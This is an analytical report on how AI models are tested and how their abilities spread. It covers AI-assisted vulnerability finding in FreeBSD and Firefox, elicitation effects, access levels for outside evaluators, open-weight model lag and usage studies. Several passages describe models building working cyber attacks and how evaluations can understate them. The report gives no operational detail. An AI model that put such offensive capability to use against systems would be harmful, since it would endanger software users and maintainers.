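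In *System Over Model*, Fort responded to the objection that he had told the models where to look. He wrote a simple program that sends whole files to a cheap model and then has a model recheck each reported flaw several times. Six models, some of them not in his first test, found the FreeBSD flaw in 13 of 18 runs (72% sensitivity) and cleared the repaired version in 17 of 18 (94% specificity). At those rates, the program would find about 7 of the 10 flaws in the same 10,000 functions and raise about 555 false alarms.

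That specificity also understates the problem of false reports, because it counts only those about this one flaw. The security trainer clearbluejar, in *System Over Model, Tested*, ran Fort's program on about 50 FreeBSD files with an open-weight model from Google. The program passed 30 findings, but only one was a real defect, and it wasn't the flaw that Mythos had found. When clearbluejar rescanned the file containing Mythos's flaw, the same model found it 17 times out of 17, so the first miss was bad luck. The false reports were the more lasting problem, though an additional check on whether an attacker could reach the code cut the 30 findings to 5.

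These tests all had the advantage of hindsight. Fort's better evidence comes from running his program on all of the roughly 35,000 files in FreeBSD's kernel, the core of the operating system. He used GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's cheapest model. Hundreds of findings passed the program's own checks, and his team reviewed the most promising 30 to 40. Several were real, including a memory error that had apparently been there for 26 years, although FreeBSD had not yet decided how serious it was. This scan, a similar one of OpenBSD and all of the tests together cost less than $100 in model use, not counting the reviewers' time.

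AISLE has also found new flaws with its main commercial system. FreeBSD published eight security advisories in April 2026, and Fort, in *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days*, credits three to Anthropic and three to AISLE, his own company. The sample is small and convenient for AISLE, but it is evidence that Mythos is not the only system that can find such flaws. *Code-Augur* (2026) describes another search system, which used the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro to find a wolfSSL flaw first reported as a Mythos finding. The search took two and a quarter hours and cost $1.39.

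### What Mythos could do that other models could not

None of these tests includes Mythos under the same conditions, so they can't measure how much better it would have done. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June. Its review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), treats finding a flaw and building a working attack on it as separate abilities and reaches a different conclusion about each.

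Mythos Preview was clearly ahead at building attacks. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure this ability, and estimated that Mythos was 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Some of the scores came from the developers, but government testers also found a gap. Mosk cites an American government test on which Mythos scored 57.2, GPT-5.5 40.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 38.1. The British AI Security Institute (AISI) also had access to the model, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* reports that Mythos turned flaws in Firefox into 181 usable attacks, compared with two for Anthropic's previous flagship.

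Fort asked his small models how they would attack the FreeBSD flaw. They reasoned fairly well about it, and several suggested ways around a practical obstacle. None came up with Mythos's solution, and Fort didn't test whether their suggestions would work.

It is much less clear that Mythos was better at finding flaws. Epoch AI counted serious vulnerabilities at 21 organisations and found 142% more in April than in a typical month of 2025, and 262% more in May. But Project Glasswing gave its members free use of the model, so the organisations may have found more because they searched more. Mythos found just one minor flaw in the file-transfer software curl, whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Curl is unusually well checked, so this result may not be typical, but it suggests that some of Mythos's success elsewhere came from searching code that nobody had yet searched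 with AI.

Epoch AI thinks Mythos's main advantages in finding flaws are that it raises fewer false alarms and judges the severity of flaws better. At launch, Anthropic did not say how often the model had flagged sound code, which Schneier on Security criticised. Anthropic's later scan of open-source projects provides a little evidence, since reviewers confirmed about 91% of the reports they checked. That rate is far higher than clearbluejar's one in 30, but Anthropic scanned different code, and the reviewers checked only flaws that Mythos had rated as serious.

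Teams without Mythos could still find serious flaws by building a good search system and reading through many false reports. Mythos was much better at building working attacks, which also helps prove that a flaw is real. Fort argues that defenders seldom need a complete attack. If he is right, restricting access to Mythos withheld something more valuable to attackers than to most defenders, though maintainers with no time to read false reports would also have benefited from it.

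### How much better elicitation improves the same model

Opus 4.6's two very different results on the OpenBSD flaw are an extreme example of a common pattern. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to compare the value of different elicitation techniques. Suppose a technique raises the score of a model trained with an amount of computing *C*. If a model without the technique would need *C*′ to reach the same score, the technique's compute-equivalent gain is *C*′/*C*.

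Most of the techniques in the review had a gain above 5. For example, researchers trained a fairly small model, Toolformer, to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On tests of mathematics and factual knowledge it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much computing to train. Teaching it to use the tools took about 0.1% of the computing used for its original training. Davidson and colleagues relied on other people's experiments. A gain of 20 on arithmetic also doesn't imply the same gain on other tasks. Developers have since built some of these techniques into their models, so the 2023 figures may not apply to current ones.

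More recent measurements show that a model's score can still depend heavily on how much work the tester lets it do. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the AI Security Institute gave models far more tokens than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by an average of 11.7 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points. The same approach added only 0.3 points each on a medical test and one of the programming tests.

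In half of the runs, the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, which a user with an unsolved problem can't do. Without this help, the gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 8.3 points. The FrontierMath result is imprecise because it comes from only 12 problems. But in a set of cybersecurity challenges, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. David and Gervais limited their models to 250,000 input tokens at each stage, which may explain some of the failures in their test.

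McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually gain more from a large budget. A tester who keeps using last year's budget will therefore tend to underestimate new models by more than old ones.

Skill matters as well as budget. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) collects cases in which a second team got far more out of AI than the first had. Meta reported that models succeeded on 5% of one kind of hacking task and 24% of another, and Google researchers raised these figures to 100% and 76% by changing the software around the model. On another set of challenges, an early study reported up to 40% success with GPT-4o, and a later team reached 92% after five weeks of work.

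Petrov and Volkov, of Palisade Research, then offered $7,500 in prizes to see what other people could do. They chose 20 challenges, expecting their own AI agent to solve about half. Four of the seven AI entries solved 19, including one from an individual who had spent 17 hours designing it. In a second, harder competition, the best outside entry solved 20 of 62 challenges. Palisade's best solved 5, largely because Palisade had not designed its software to interact with other machines.

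The organisers invited nine startups that specialise in AI hacking, and none accepted. The highest-ranked AI entry in both competitions came from a startup that had contacted the organisers without an invitation. This supports von Hippel's view that it is hard to identify the right people in advance, although one small case is not much evidence.

A small group of testers will therefore tend to understate what a model can do, and people will keep finding abilities after release as they learn to use it better. Published research can make this worse by treating what one team achieved with its set-up as the model's limit. *Frontier Lag* (2026) points out that unless researchers say how they elicited a model's abilities, their claims about those abilities are only about one way of testing it. But better elicitation doesn't always require public release. A developer could run a competition like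 Palisade's with vetted entrants and would probably learn a lot about abilities it already knew to test, though the competition would be less likely to reveal a use that nobody had thought of.

### What outside evaluators can test

Access also determines which techniques outsiders can try. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access, which lets evaluators send prompts and read the answers, from grey-box and white-box access, which expose progressively more of the model's internals.

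| Access | What outside researchers can test | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Released product only | The model with its safeguards switched on | Refusals and usage limits can hide abilities |
| Black-box access before release | Answers and, if the developer agrees, written reasoning and versions without refusals or filters | Nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of possible prompts |
| Grey-box access | The above, plus the effects of further training and the probability of each possible next word | Evaluators could work out some trade secrets |
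| White-box access | The above, plus what happens when researchers inspect or change the model's internal workings | The greatest risk of theft or misuse |

Training a model further or changing its internal workings can bring out harmful abilities that prompting doesn't reveal. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers of closed models could allow both kinds of test through structured access or on their own premises.

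Evaluators also need information from the developer. If a model fails a test, it helps to know whether the developer removed that subject from the training data or told the model not to discuss it. Results from the developer's own tests can show outsiders where to look further. Charnock and colleagues, citing Longpre and colleagues (2025), add that outside reviewers bring different expertise and methods, which can expose the developer's blind spots.

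The last requirement is time. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, evaluators should have at least 20 business days for most models, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests and try obvious prompts, but they usually can't build new software around the model or repeat tests that went wrong. Even 20 business days, or four weeks, is less than the five weeks it took to get GPT-4o from 40% to 92%.

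## Measurements of how fast capabilities reach other developers

An outside evaluator who gets only a week with a new model may be able to study a similar one a few months later, because other developers catch up. The faster they catch up, the less any one company's release decision matters. If a rival publishes the weights of an equally good model after three months, people whom the first company turned away can start experimenting then. Researchers have measured this lag in several ways, and their estimates range from about two months to more than two years.

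### How long it took to match GPT-3

The most detailed study is Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, from Rethink Priorities. It focuses on GPT-3, which OpenAI described in a paper in May 2020, and also covers eight related models, following events up to late 2022.

DeepMind finished training a better model, Gopher, after seven months. But it kept Gopher closed and did not publish a paper about it until December 2021. Anyone relying on published papers would have thought DeepMind took 19 months.

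Meta released OPT-175B, which was about as good as GPT-3, 23 months after GPT-3's paper. It shared the weights with researchers who applied for them, and Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands of people could qualify. In November 2022, two and a half years after the paper, he was still 90% confident that nobody could simply download a model clearly better than GPT-3. The lag was therefore short for a rich rival, much longer for an approved researcher, and longer still for everyone else.

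OPT-175B was also much cheaper to build, according to Cottier's estimates. The ranges in brackets are his 90% confidence intervals.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| Computing cost including experiments and failed attempts | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
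| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Project length | 92 days | 78 days |

Most of the saving came from Meta using a newer generation of NVIDIA chips, which could be up to six times as efficient as the generation OpenAI had used.

Better training methods soon offered a further saving. In March 2022, too late to help Meta, DeepMind researchers showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Using their results, Cottier calculated that a model with 15 billion parameters, trained on 1.17 trillion tokens, should match GPT-3 with a third as many training operations. Training a model takes roughly 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, took about 3.15 × 10^23 operations, and the smaller model would take about 1.05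 × 10^23.

Even so, the cost of computing was the main obstacle to matching GPT-3, and a shortage of expertise was the next. The two are connected, because a skilled team wastes less. In a simplified version of Cottier's model, the computing budget for a project is:

*P* × *d* × *k* / *u*

Here *P* is the list price of renting chips for the final training run if they worked at their full theoretical speed, about $0.8 million for a copy of GPT-3 in 2022. The team pays a fraction *d* of the list price and achieves a fraction *u* of the theoretical speed, and the whole project uses *k* times as much computing as the final run. An expert team with its own chips might have *d* = 0.3, *k* = 2 and *u* = 0.5, and need about $1 million. A less experienced team that rents chips might have *d* = 0.63, *k* = 5 and *u* = 0.3, and need over $8 million for the same model.

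Very few groups had the skill or the money. Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known model of this kind had come from a company with more than $10 million in capital or from a partnership that included one. EleutherAI, an independent group of volunteers, tried to replicate GPT-3 with free computing from a cloud company, but produced only a smaller and weaker model.

### Ways for a capability to spread

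Cottier defines diffusion as a developer acquiring a model, dataset, piece of code or idea that someone else already had, and he distinguishes four mechanisms by which this happens.

- In open publication, the original developer makes the thing itself available, as when a company publishes a model's weights.
- In replication, another developer trains a model of the same design from scratch and gets within 2% of the original's performance on the same benchmarks.
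- In incremental research, a developer makes a fairly small change to a known method and ends up with something comparable or better.
- In multiple discovery, two developers arrive at the same idea or result independently.

Until May 2022, capabilities most commonly reached other developers through incremental research. Cottier found nine models that companies had built this way, and none of the companies had made the weights widely available. The release of OPT-175B that month gave more people direct access to such a model than had worked on building one.

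Secrecy does little to stop other developers from making the same discovery independently, so it matters how soon they would have done so. Cottier doubts that independent discovery played much part in the spread of GPT-3-like models. He estimates that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and on the benefits of scale, another developer would have taken six months to discover the same things, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. To judge how surprising GPT-3 was, he also estimated when people would have expected such a model. His three methods gave dates 25, 2 and 12 months after GPT-3's paper. Their weighted average is 11 months, but it is not very informative because the estimates are so far apart.

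A developer can also keep a model secret while other people publish most of what is needed to build one. Cottier calls this a diffusion cascade. For example, OpenAI did not release the software it had used to train GPT-3, but researchers led by NVIDIA published Megatron-LM, a set of tools for training large models across many chips. Meta used it to train OPT-175B, and AI21 Labs in Israel, EleutherAI and the international project behind the open model BLOOM used it for their own models. Datasets, smaller models and descriptions of methods can provide other parts of what is needed. No single publication is enough to reproduce the model, so it is hard for researchers to know when publishing a tool will matter.

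Developers can slow this process by publishing later. Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine, both partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. These figures depend on guesses about how fast the companies could have worked. He thinks GPT-3 finished training in October 2019 and allows three months for testing and writing, so the paper could have appeared in January 2020. A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that the company had delayed the paper, but that a few months didn't really count. However, the fastest rival needed only seven months, so a four-month delay may not be trivial.

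### Whether rivals only needed to see that it worked

DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers to build something like GPT-3. Cottier thinks they mainly lacked the insight that such a model would be so useful and that making models larger would improve them so predictably. If he is right, OpenAI gave its closest rivals most of what they were missing by demonstrating GPT-3, without giving them the weights.

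Users may have done much to show other developers what GPT-3 could do. Shevlane reports that OpenAI wrote the GPT-3 paper to avoid attracting attention. According to Cottier, interest surged only after people with API access began posting on Twitter what they had made. He ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that most sped up the development of similar models, ahead of donated computing and free software. Google, as well as OpenAI, could therefore have learned something from the web pages that Sharif Shameem generated in the summer of 2020.

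Geoffrey Irving, a researcher at DeepMind, told Cottier that GPT-3 had given the company's work on large models "an organizational push". A former Google engineer said that Google clearly had the resources to make an equivalent model earlier, but was unsure whether it would have been a priority. Google, which was at least as rich as DeepMind but had paid less attention to scale, took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3.

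But Irving also said that DeepMind had started scaling up its models soon after he arrived in October 2019, months before the GPT-3 paper. Cottier's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. At the low end, knowing about it hardly mattered. Cottier couldn't separate the effect of the paper from the effects of publicity and gossip between researchers. The paper gave GPT-3's size and described its training, so rivals learned much more from it than they would have from a demonstration.

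The claim also applies only to companies that could act on the insight. Meta knew about GPT-3 from the start but took almost two years to match it, and EleutherAI, which also knew about it, never matched it. A company that demonstrates a closed model should expect to lose part of its lead over its richest competitors, but smaller groups still have to wait until computing gets cheaper or someone publishes the weights.

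### Leaks and distillation

Cottier left out leaks and espionage because neither seemed to have mattered for large language models up to then, but that changed within months. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of a new model, LLaMA, to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on 4chan, and anyone could download them. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) begins a timeline of important open-weight models with LLaMA, although Meta had not intended to give it to everyone.

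Vetting works badly for weights because a single careless or rebellious recipient can leak them. If 1,000 people have the files and each has a 1 in 200 chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is over 99%. The participants in Project Glasswing could leak what they learned from Claude Mythos Preview, but not the model itself.

People can copy a model's behaviour even when its weights are kept on a server. In distillation, a developer sends a model many prompts, records its answers, and trains another model to produce similar ones. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Doing it to a competitor's model without permission is contentious.

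In 2026, Anthropic and the White House accused Chinese developers of distilling American models. The White House wrote in a memorandum of 23 April that distilled models can look comparable on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, but "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026) replied the next day, in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always was. His example was the cybersecurity ability of GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

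Lebovic's argument is about how good the models are and doesn't settle how their developers made them. A company might distil a competitor's model for some skills and do its own research on others, so a good score is not evidence that it copied nothing. Outsiders also have trouble checking the accusations, since the API's owner holds the records of who sent which prompts. But if the memorandum is right about some models, those models will look closer to the best ones on a benchmark than they are.

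Distillation is also easiest when anyone can sign up. A competitor would have found it much harder to collect millions of answers from Mythos Preview, which a few dozen organisations could use, than from a public chatbot. A developer can also improve its model by letting it practise in controlled environments, which doesn't require access to anyone else's model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained its next model, GLM-5.3, to find vulnerabilities this way.

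### What followed DeepSeek's R1

When a developer publishes its method along with the weights, others can use several of these routes at once. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024 and hid most of the model's reasoning from users. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a comparable model, R1, and a paper explaining how it had taught the model to reason by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. It also published six smaller models that it had trained on R1's answers.

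Other people began testing DeepSeek's method within about a week. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used it to teach a small model a number game for less than $30. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, started a public project to rebuild the training code and data, which DeepSeek had not released.

The Berkeley experiment was a cheap check that R1's training method worked, and it gave others a starting point for trying the method on something else. It was not a replication of R1 by Cottier's definition, because a small model that is good at one game falls far short of R1's general ability. OpenAI's release had shown other developers that training a model to reason was worthwhile, and DeepSeek's release saved them much of the work of finding out how. This illustrates the difference between spreading a capability and spreading the knowledge needed to improve it.

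### Current estimates of the lag

Most of the recent research measures how long an open-weight model takes to match a level of performance after another model first reaches it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses an index that combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several estimates, some based on Epoch AI's own similar index. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) uses the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, compares models on 17 separate benchmarks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from Epoch AI, give estimates for cybersecurity.

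| Source | Open-weight models | Basis for comparison | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China | General index | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December 2026 |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, from the US | General index | 175 days at release |
| Epoch AI | The best since January 2026 | General index | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Leading models | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
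| *How far behind are open models?* | Leading models | 9 public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Leading models | 8 private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, from China | 70 short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Almost 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro, from China | 70 short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, from China | Cybersecurity index | 6–7 months |

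Raschka measures the lag from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well as an open-weight model to the day the open-weight model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its level. The lag then grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, so it had reached 93 days by 3 December. Two people using the same data can therefore quote quite different figures, depending on the date they measure to.

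This method also tends to make the lag look short. Suppose the best closed score jumps from 100 to 130 on 1 January. An open model that scores 101 on 1 March counts as two months behind, and so does one that scores 130. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, 71 days after OpenAI released GPT-4o, and Raschka puts its lag at 71 days. But SemiAnalysis, using benchmarks suited to models of that period, finds that no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o came out. Both can be right if Llama beat every closed model released before GPT-4o but did not match GPT-4o.

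Small errors in the scores can also change the measured lag by months. In Epoch AI's data, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, with an uncertainty range of 148 to 159. Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, had scored 153.5, and GPT-5, released more than eight months earlier, had scored 150.0. The three models' ranges overlap, so the lag for a single model is much less certain than it looks from the scores. Averaging over several models reduces this uncertainty. Epoch AI's average lag was three months in October 2025 and four months for the first part of 2026, a change too small to establish a trend.

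Mozilla's estimate of the lag is derived from the length of tasks that models can complete. The evaluation group METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, and finds the length at which a model has a 50% success rate. Mozilla found that this length was 1.74 times as long for closed models as for open ones, and that it doubled every 5.5 months for closed models. Open models therefore lagged by 5.5 × log₂(1.74), or about 4.4 months. Open models were improving faster, with their task length doubling every 3.9 months. If closed models had been improving at that rate, the same difference in ability would be a lag of only about three months.

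The choice of test probably matters more than any of this. In the LessWrong analysis, open models were about four months further behind on benchmarks with private questions than on public ones. Both open and closed developers can tune a model to a public test or accidentally train on its questions, so the difference suggests that open developers benefit more from this.

Long tasks also reveal differences between models that look similar on short ones. AISI's short tasks test particular skills, such as finding a flaw in a website, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6. AISI also uses a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. On average it got about as far as the older Opus 4.5. AISI has fewer of these simulations and treats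 them as weaker evidence, but they are closer to what a real attacker would have to do.

News coverage at the time made the gap look smaller. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2's ability to work as an agent rivalled that of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, then among the best public models. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks at release, but less capable than Opus 4.8.

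### One model, several lags

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, is an important case because it came out after Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview and because people disagree about whether it had caught up with the best closed models. It could count as level with them or as months behind.

Anthropic researchers say in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that models with capabilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived", about five months after Mythos Preview was announced. Like Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, had one in less than three. However, Z.ai is only one company, and Anthropic sells a competing product.

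By contrast, Barry's lag of six to seven months would put GLM-5.3, released in August, on par with models from January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 would then be able to do the same kind of thing as Mythos, but not as well. Axios reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and beat Claude Fable 5, which was two months older. That would mean there was no lag, but Fable 5's safeguards against cyber misuse may have lowered its score.

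The measured delay also depends on which start and end dates are used. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model. Those partners waited two weeks less than everyone else. The start date can vary too. Anthropic had Mythos Preview for some time before it told anyone, so the delay could be counted from either point.

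AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare, much like Toner's adaptation buffer. It finds that the gap has narrowed from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months. AISI warns that its results don't predict how soon open models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Judging by GLM-5.3, open models took less than half a year to match some of those abilities.

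### Comparing GPT-3 with today

Cottier's 23 months and Raschka's 3 measure different things, so they don't show that capabilities now spread about eight times as fast. Cottier measured how long it took to match one exceptional model, while Raschka measures how long ago the best open model's current level was first reached. GPT-3 was a large jump, and almost nobody was trying to publish an equivalent when it came out. Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within about six months, so a developer that is somewhat behind today will nearly always match some recent model.

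Cottier also counted closed models such as Gopher, which the recent estimates leave out. If Raschka had used his own method in December 2020, Gopher would not have appeared in the results. Cottier looked at how each model was trained and judged whether its developer had set out to copy GPT-3. A general index can't distinguish a replication from a model that reached the same score in another way.

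Some of the change is surely real. Several Chinese companies now publish the weights of very strong models within months of each other, and nothing like that happened in 2020. The change is hard to measure properly because that requires applying one method to both periods, and no single set of benchmarks suits both. For example, *How far behind is open-source AI?* applies today's hard tests to models going back to 2023, and the earliest models score so low that their ranking is partly noise.

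### What a matching score leaves out

An open model that matches a closed model from four months ago still trails the closed model that people can buy today. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, argues that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up. Someone restricted to open models could then be only a few months behind and still miss the newest closed model's latest capabilities.

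Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could also pull ahead in some areas by training models directly on users' feedback. If this works, selling access to a closed model would both help competitors copy the model and extend its developer's lead.

The lag also understates how long some abilities of closed models have existed. Raschka points out that companies may reach a score with a private model long before they sell one that can match it. Gopher was private for a year, and a method based on public releases would have dated its abilities to the wrong year.

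However, open models may be better than their scores suggest. AISI did not try to get the most out of the ones it tested and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Open models are also cheaper to run. One long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone with $85 could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek, which might partly make up for its lower ability if the attempts fail for different reasons. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that some AI researchers were still using GLM-5.2 weeks after its release because it was fast and simple, qualities that capability scores don't measure.

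A model can be good enough for many purposes even if it is far behind the best ones. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could create working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. An attacker who can do this gains little by waiting for a better model.

Some open models, such as Amazon Ergo with its 1.1 trillion parameters, are too large for an ordinary computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. A hobbyist who wants to experiment in private may therefore have to wait much longer than the three months Raschka estimated.

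## Usage records and surveys: who finds new applications

Measurements of lag can show when more people got access to a capability, but not whether they did anything new with it. The companies that host models have the best records of how people use them, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both published studies of what people ask their models to do. These studies are informative about common uses but much worse at detecting a use that only a few people have found, which is how most new applications start.

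### How companies study conversations without reading them

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by economists from OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, is one of the largest of these studies. The researchers sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and classified one message from each. A program removed names and other personal details, and a language model then assigned each message to one of 24 categories, such as translation, how-to advice or computer programming. The model also received the ten preceding messages, because a request like "10 more" is unclear on its own. To protect users' privacy, the researchers saw only the categories and never read the messages. They checked the method by comparing the model's choices with people's on a public collection of chatbot conversations.

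A predefined list of categories can hide a new use. Suppose a farmer discovers that ChatGPT can diagnose a faulty irrigation pump from a description of its noise. The model that classifies messages would label this how-to advice, a category that covers 8.5% of all messages. If thousands of other farmers copied the idea, the category would grow very slightly, and nobody at OpenAI would know why.

The sample also leaves out people under 18, deleted conversations, banned accounts, and people who opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages. Someone with a valuable business idea has a reason to opt out.

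Anthropic uses a second method, in which software groups similar conversations and then describes each group, so nobody has to think of the categories beforehand. But in its September 2025 Economic Index, a regular report on how people use its Claude models, Anthropic left out any group with fewer than 500 conversations or 250 accounts, again for privacy. In a sample of a million conversations, a use must make up at least one in 2,000 to appear. ChatGPT's users were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so under a similar rule a new use could produce over a million messages a day and still not appear.

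Anthropic also matches conversations to O\*NET, a US government database of the tasks that make up existing jobs. In March, Anthropic (2026) reported that almost all the work tasks in its latest sample had already appeared in earlier ones. This is only weak evidence that people are finding fewer new uses for Claude at work, because a database of existing job tasks can't include something nobody did before AI.

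### What the ChatGPT records show

By June 2025, 73% of messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans were unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier, though work messages also more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million a day. Nearly 80% of all use was practical guidance, looking for information or writing, while programming made up only 4.2%. Little in these categories would probably have surprised OpenAI when it launched ChatGPT.

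Chatterji and colleagues see signs of discovery in how people's habits change. When they grouped users by sign-up date, the average user in every group sent more messages over time. They attribute this partly to better models and partly to "users slowly discovering new uses for existing capabilities". The message counts don't show how much each factor contributed, or whether the added messages were for new uses or old ones.

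OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) comes closer to measuring discovery. Six months after signing up, users had tried twice as many of the 53 kinds of task on its list as they had in their first 28 days. But this is a running total, which can rise even if someone's habits stay the same. A person with a 10% chance each month of using ChatGPT for each of ten tasks will, on average, have tried one after a month and 4.7 after six months, without having learned anything. The total also counts tasks that are new to the user but may be familiar to millions of others.

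People seem to get better at using a model. In its March report, Anthropic found that conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed if the user had signed up at least six months earlier. The difference was about 3 points among people doing the same kind of task. Claude judged which conversations had succeeded, and people who had no success with it may have left within six months. Still, the finding fits the evidence that a model's apparent ability depends on the user's skill.

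Some of the clearest changes in use followed the developer's own announcements. Images and other media rose from 2% of ChatGPT messages to just over 7% in the year to July 2025, with a spike after OpenAI released a new image generator. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported a share of 7.8% after another image release. OpenAI had built and advertised these abilities, so the figures mostly show how quickly the public takes up a use the developer already knows about.

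### What outsiders found in donated conversations

Researchers outside the company can study usage more closely if users give them their records. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories, which contained 202,590 conversations. They sorted the conversations into OpenAI's 24 categories, then sorted them again with software that grouped similar conversations within each country.

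The second method showed differences between countries that the first had hidden. Translation between Urdu and English was the largest topic in Pakistan, at 7.2% of conversations. Current affairs made up 7.0% in Nigeria, and earning money online was among the top five topics in India and Pakistan. OpenAI's list covers local uses better than Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest, since it has categories for translation, health and personal reflection. But it has none for religious questions, which were common in Nigeria and Pakistan, or for making money online.

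The participants came from a website that pays people for small online jobs, which may be why so many of them asked about earning money online. The software sorted India's 88,958 conversations into only 50 topics, averaging more than 1,600 conversations each, so a use that one person had invented would not have shown up here either.

Reading the conversations helped more. One of the researchers read 100 conversations from each country that the software had classified as mainly expressing feelings or views. Chatterji and colleagues had described this kind of use as having little or no economic content, though they classified single messages and used a slightly different definition. Nearly all the conversations also contained a request. For example, a Nigerian user asked what to do after paying a large sum to an online seller who then stopped replying. Someone reading such conversations can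 notice a use they hadn't expected, which they couldn't do from the totals alone.

### Consumers and business customers

Anthropic's September 2025 report compared conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer product, with its API traffic, which it used to study businesses. It found these shares for some of the largest task types.

| Kind of task | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 36% | 44% |
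| Office and administrative support | 8% | 10% |
| Education and libraries | 12% | 4% |
| Arts, design and media | 8% | 5% |
| Science | 7% | 7% |

Businesses using the API and people using Claude.ai mostly did similar things, but the businesses used it much less for teaching and somewhat less for creative work. Their use was also more concentrated, and the difference has grown. By February 2026, the ten most common tasks accounted for 33% of API traffic, up from 28% in August 2025. On Claude.ai they accounted for 19%, down from 24% in November 2025.

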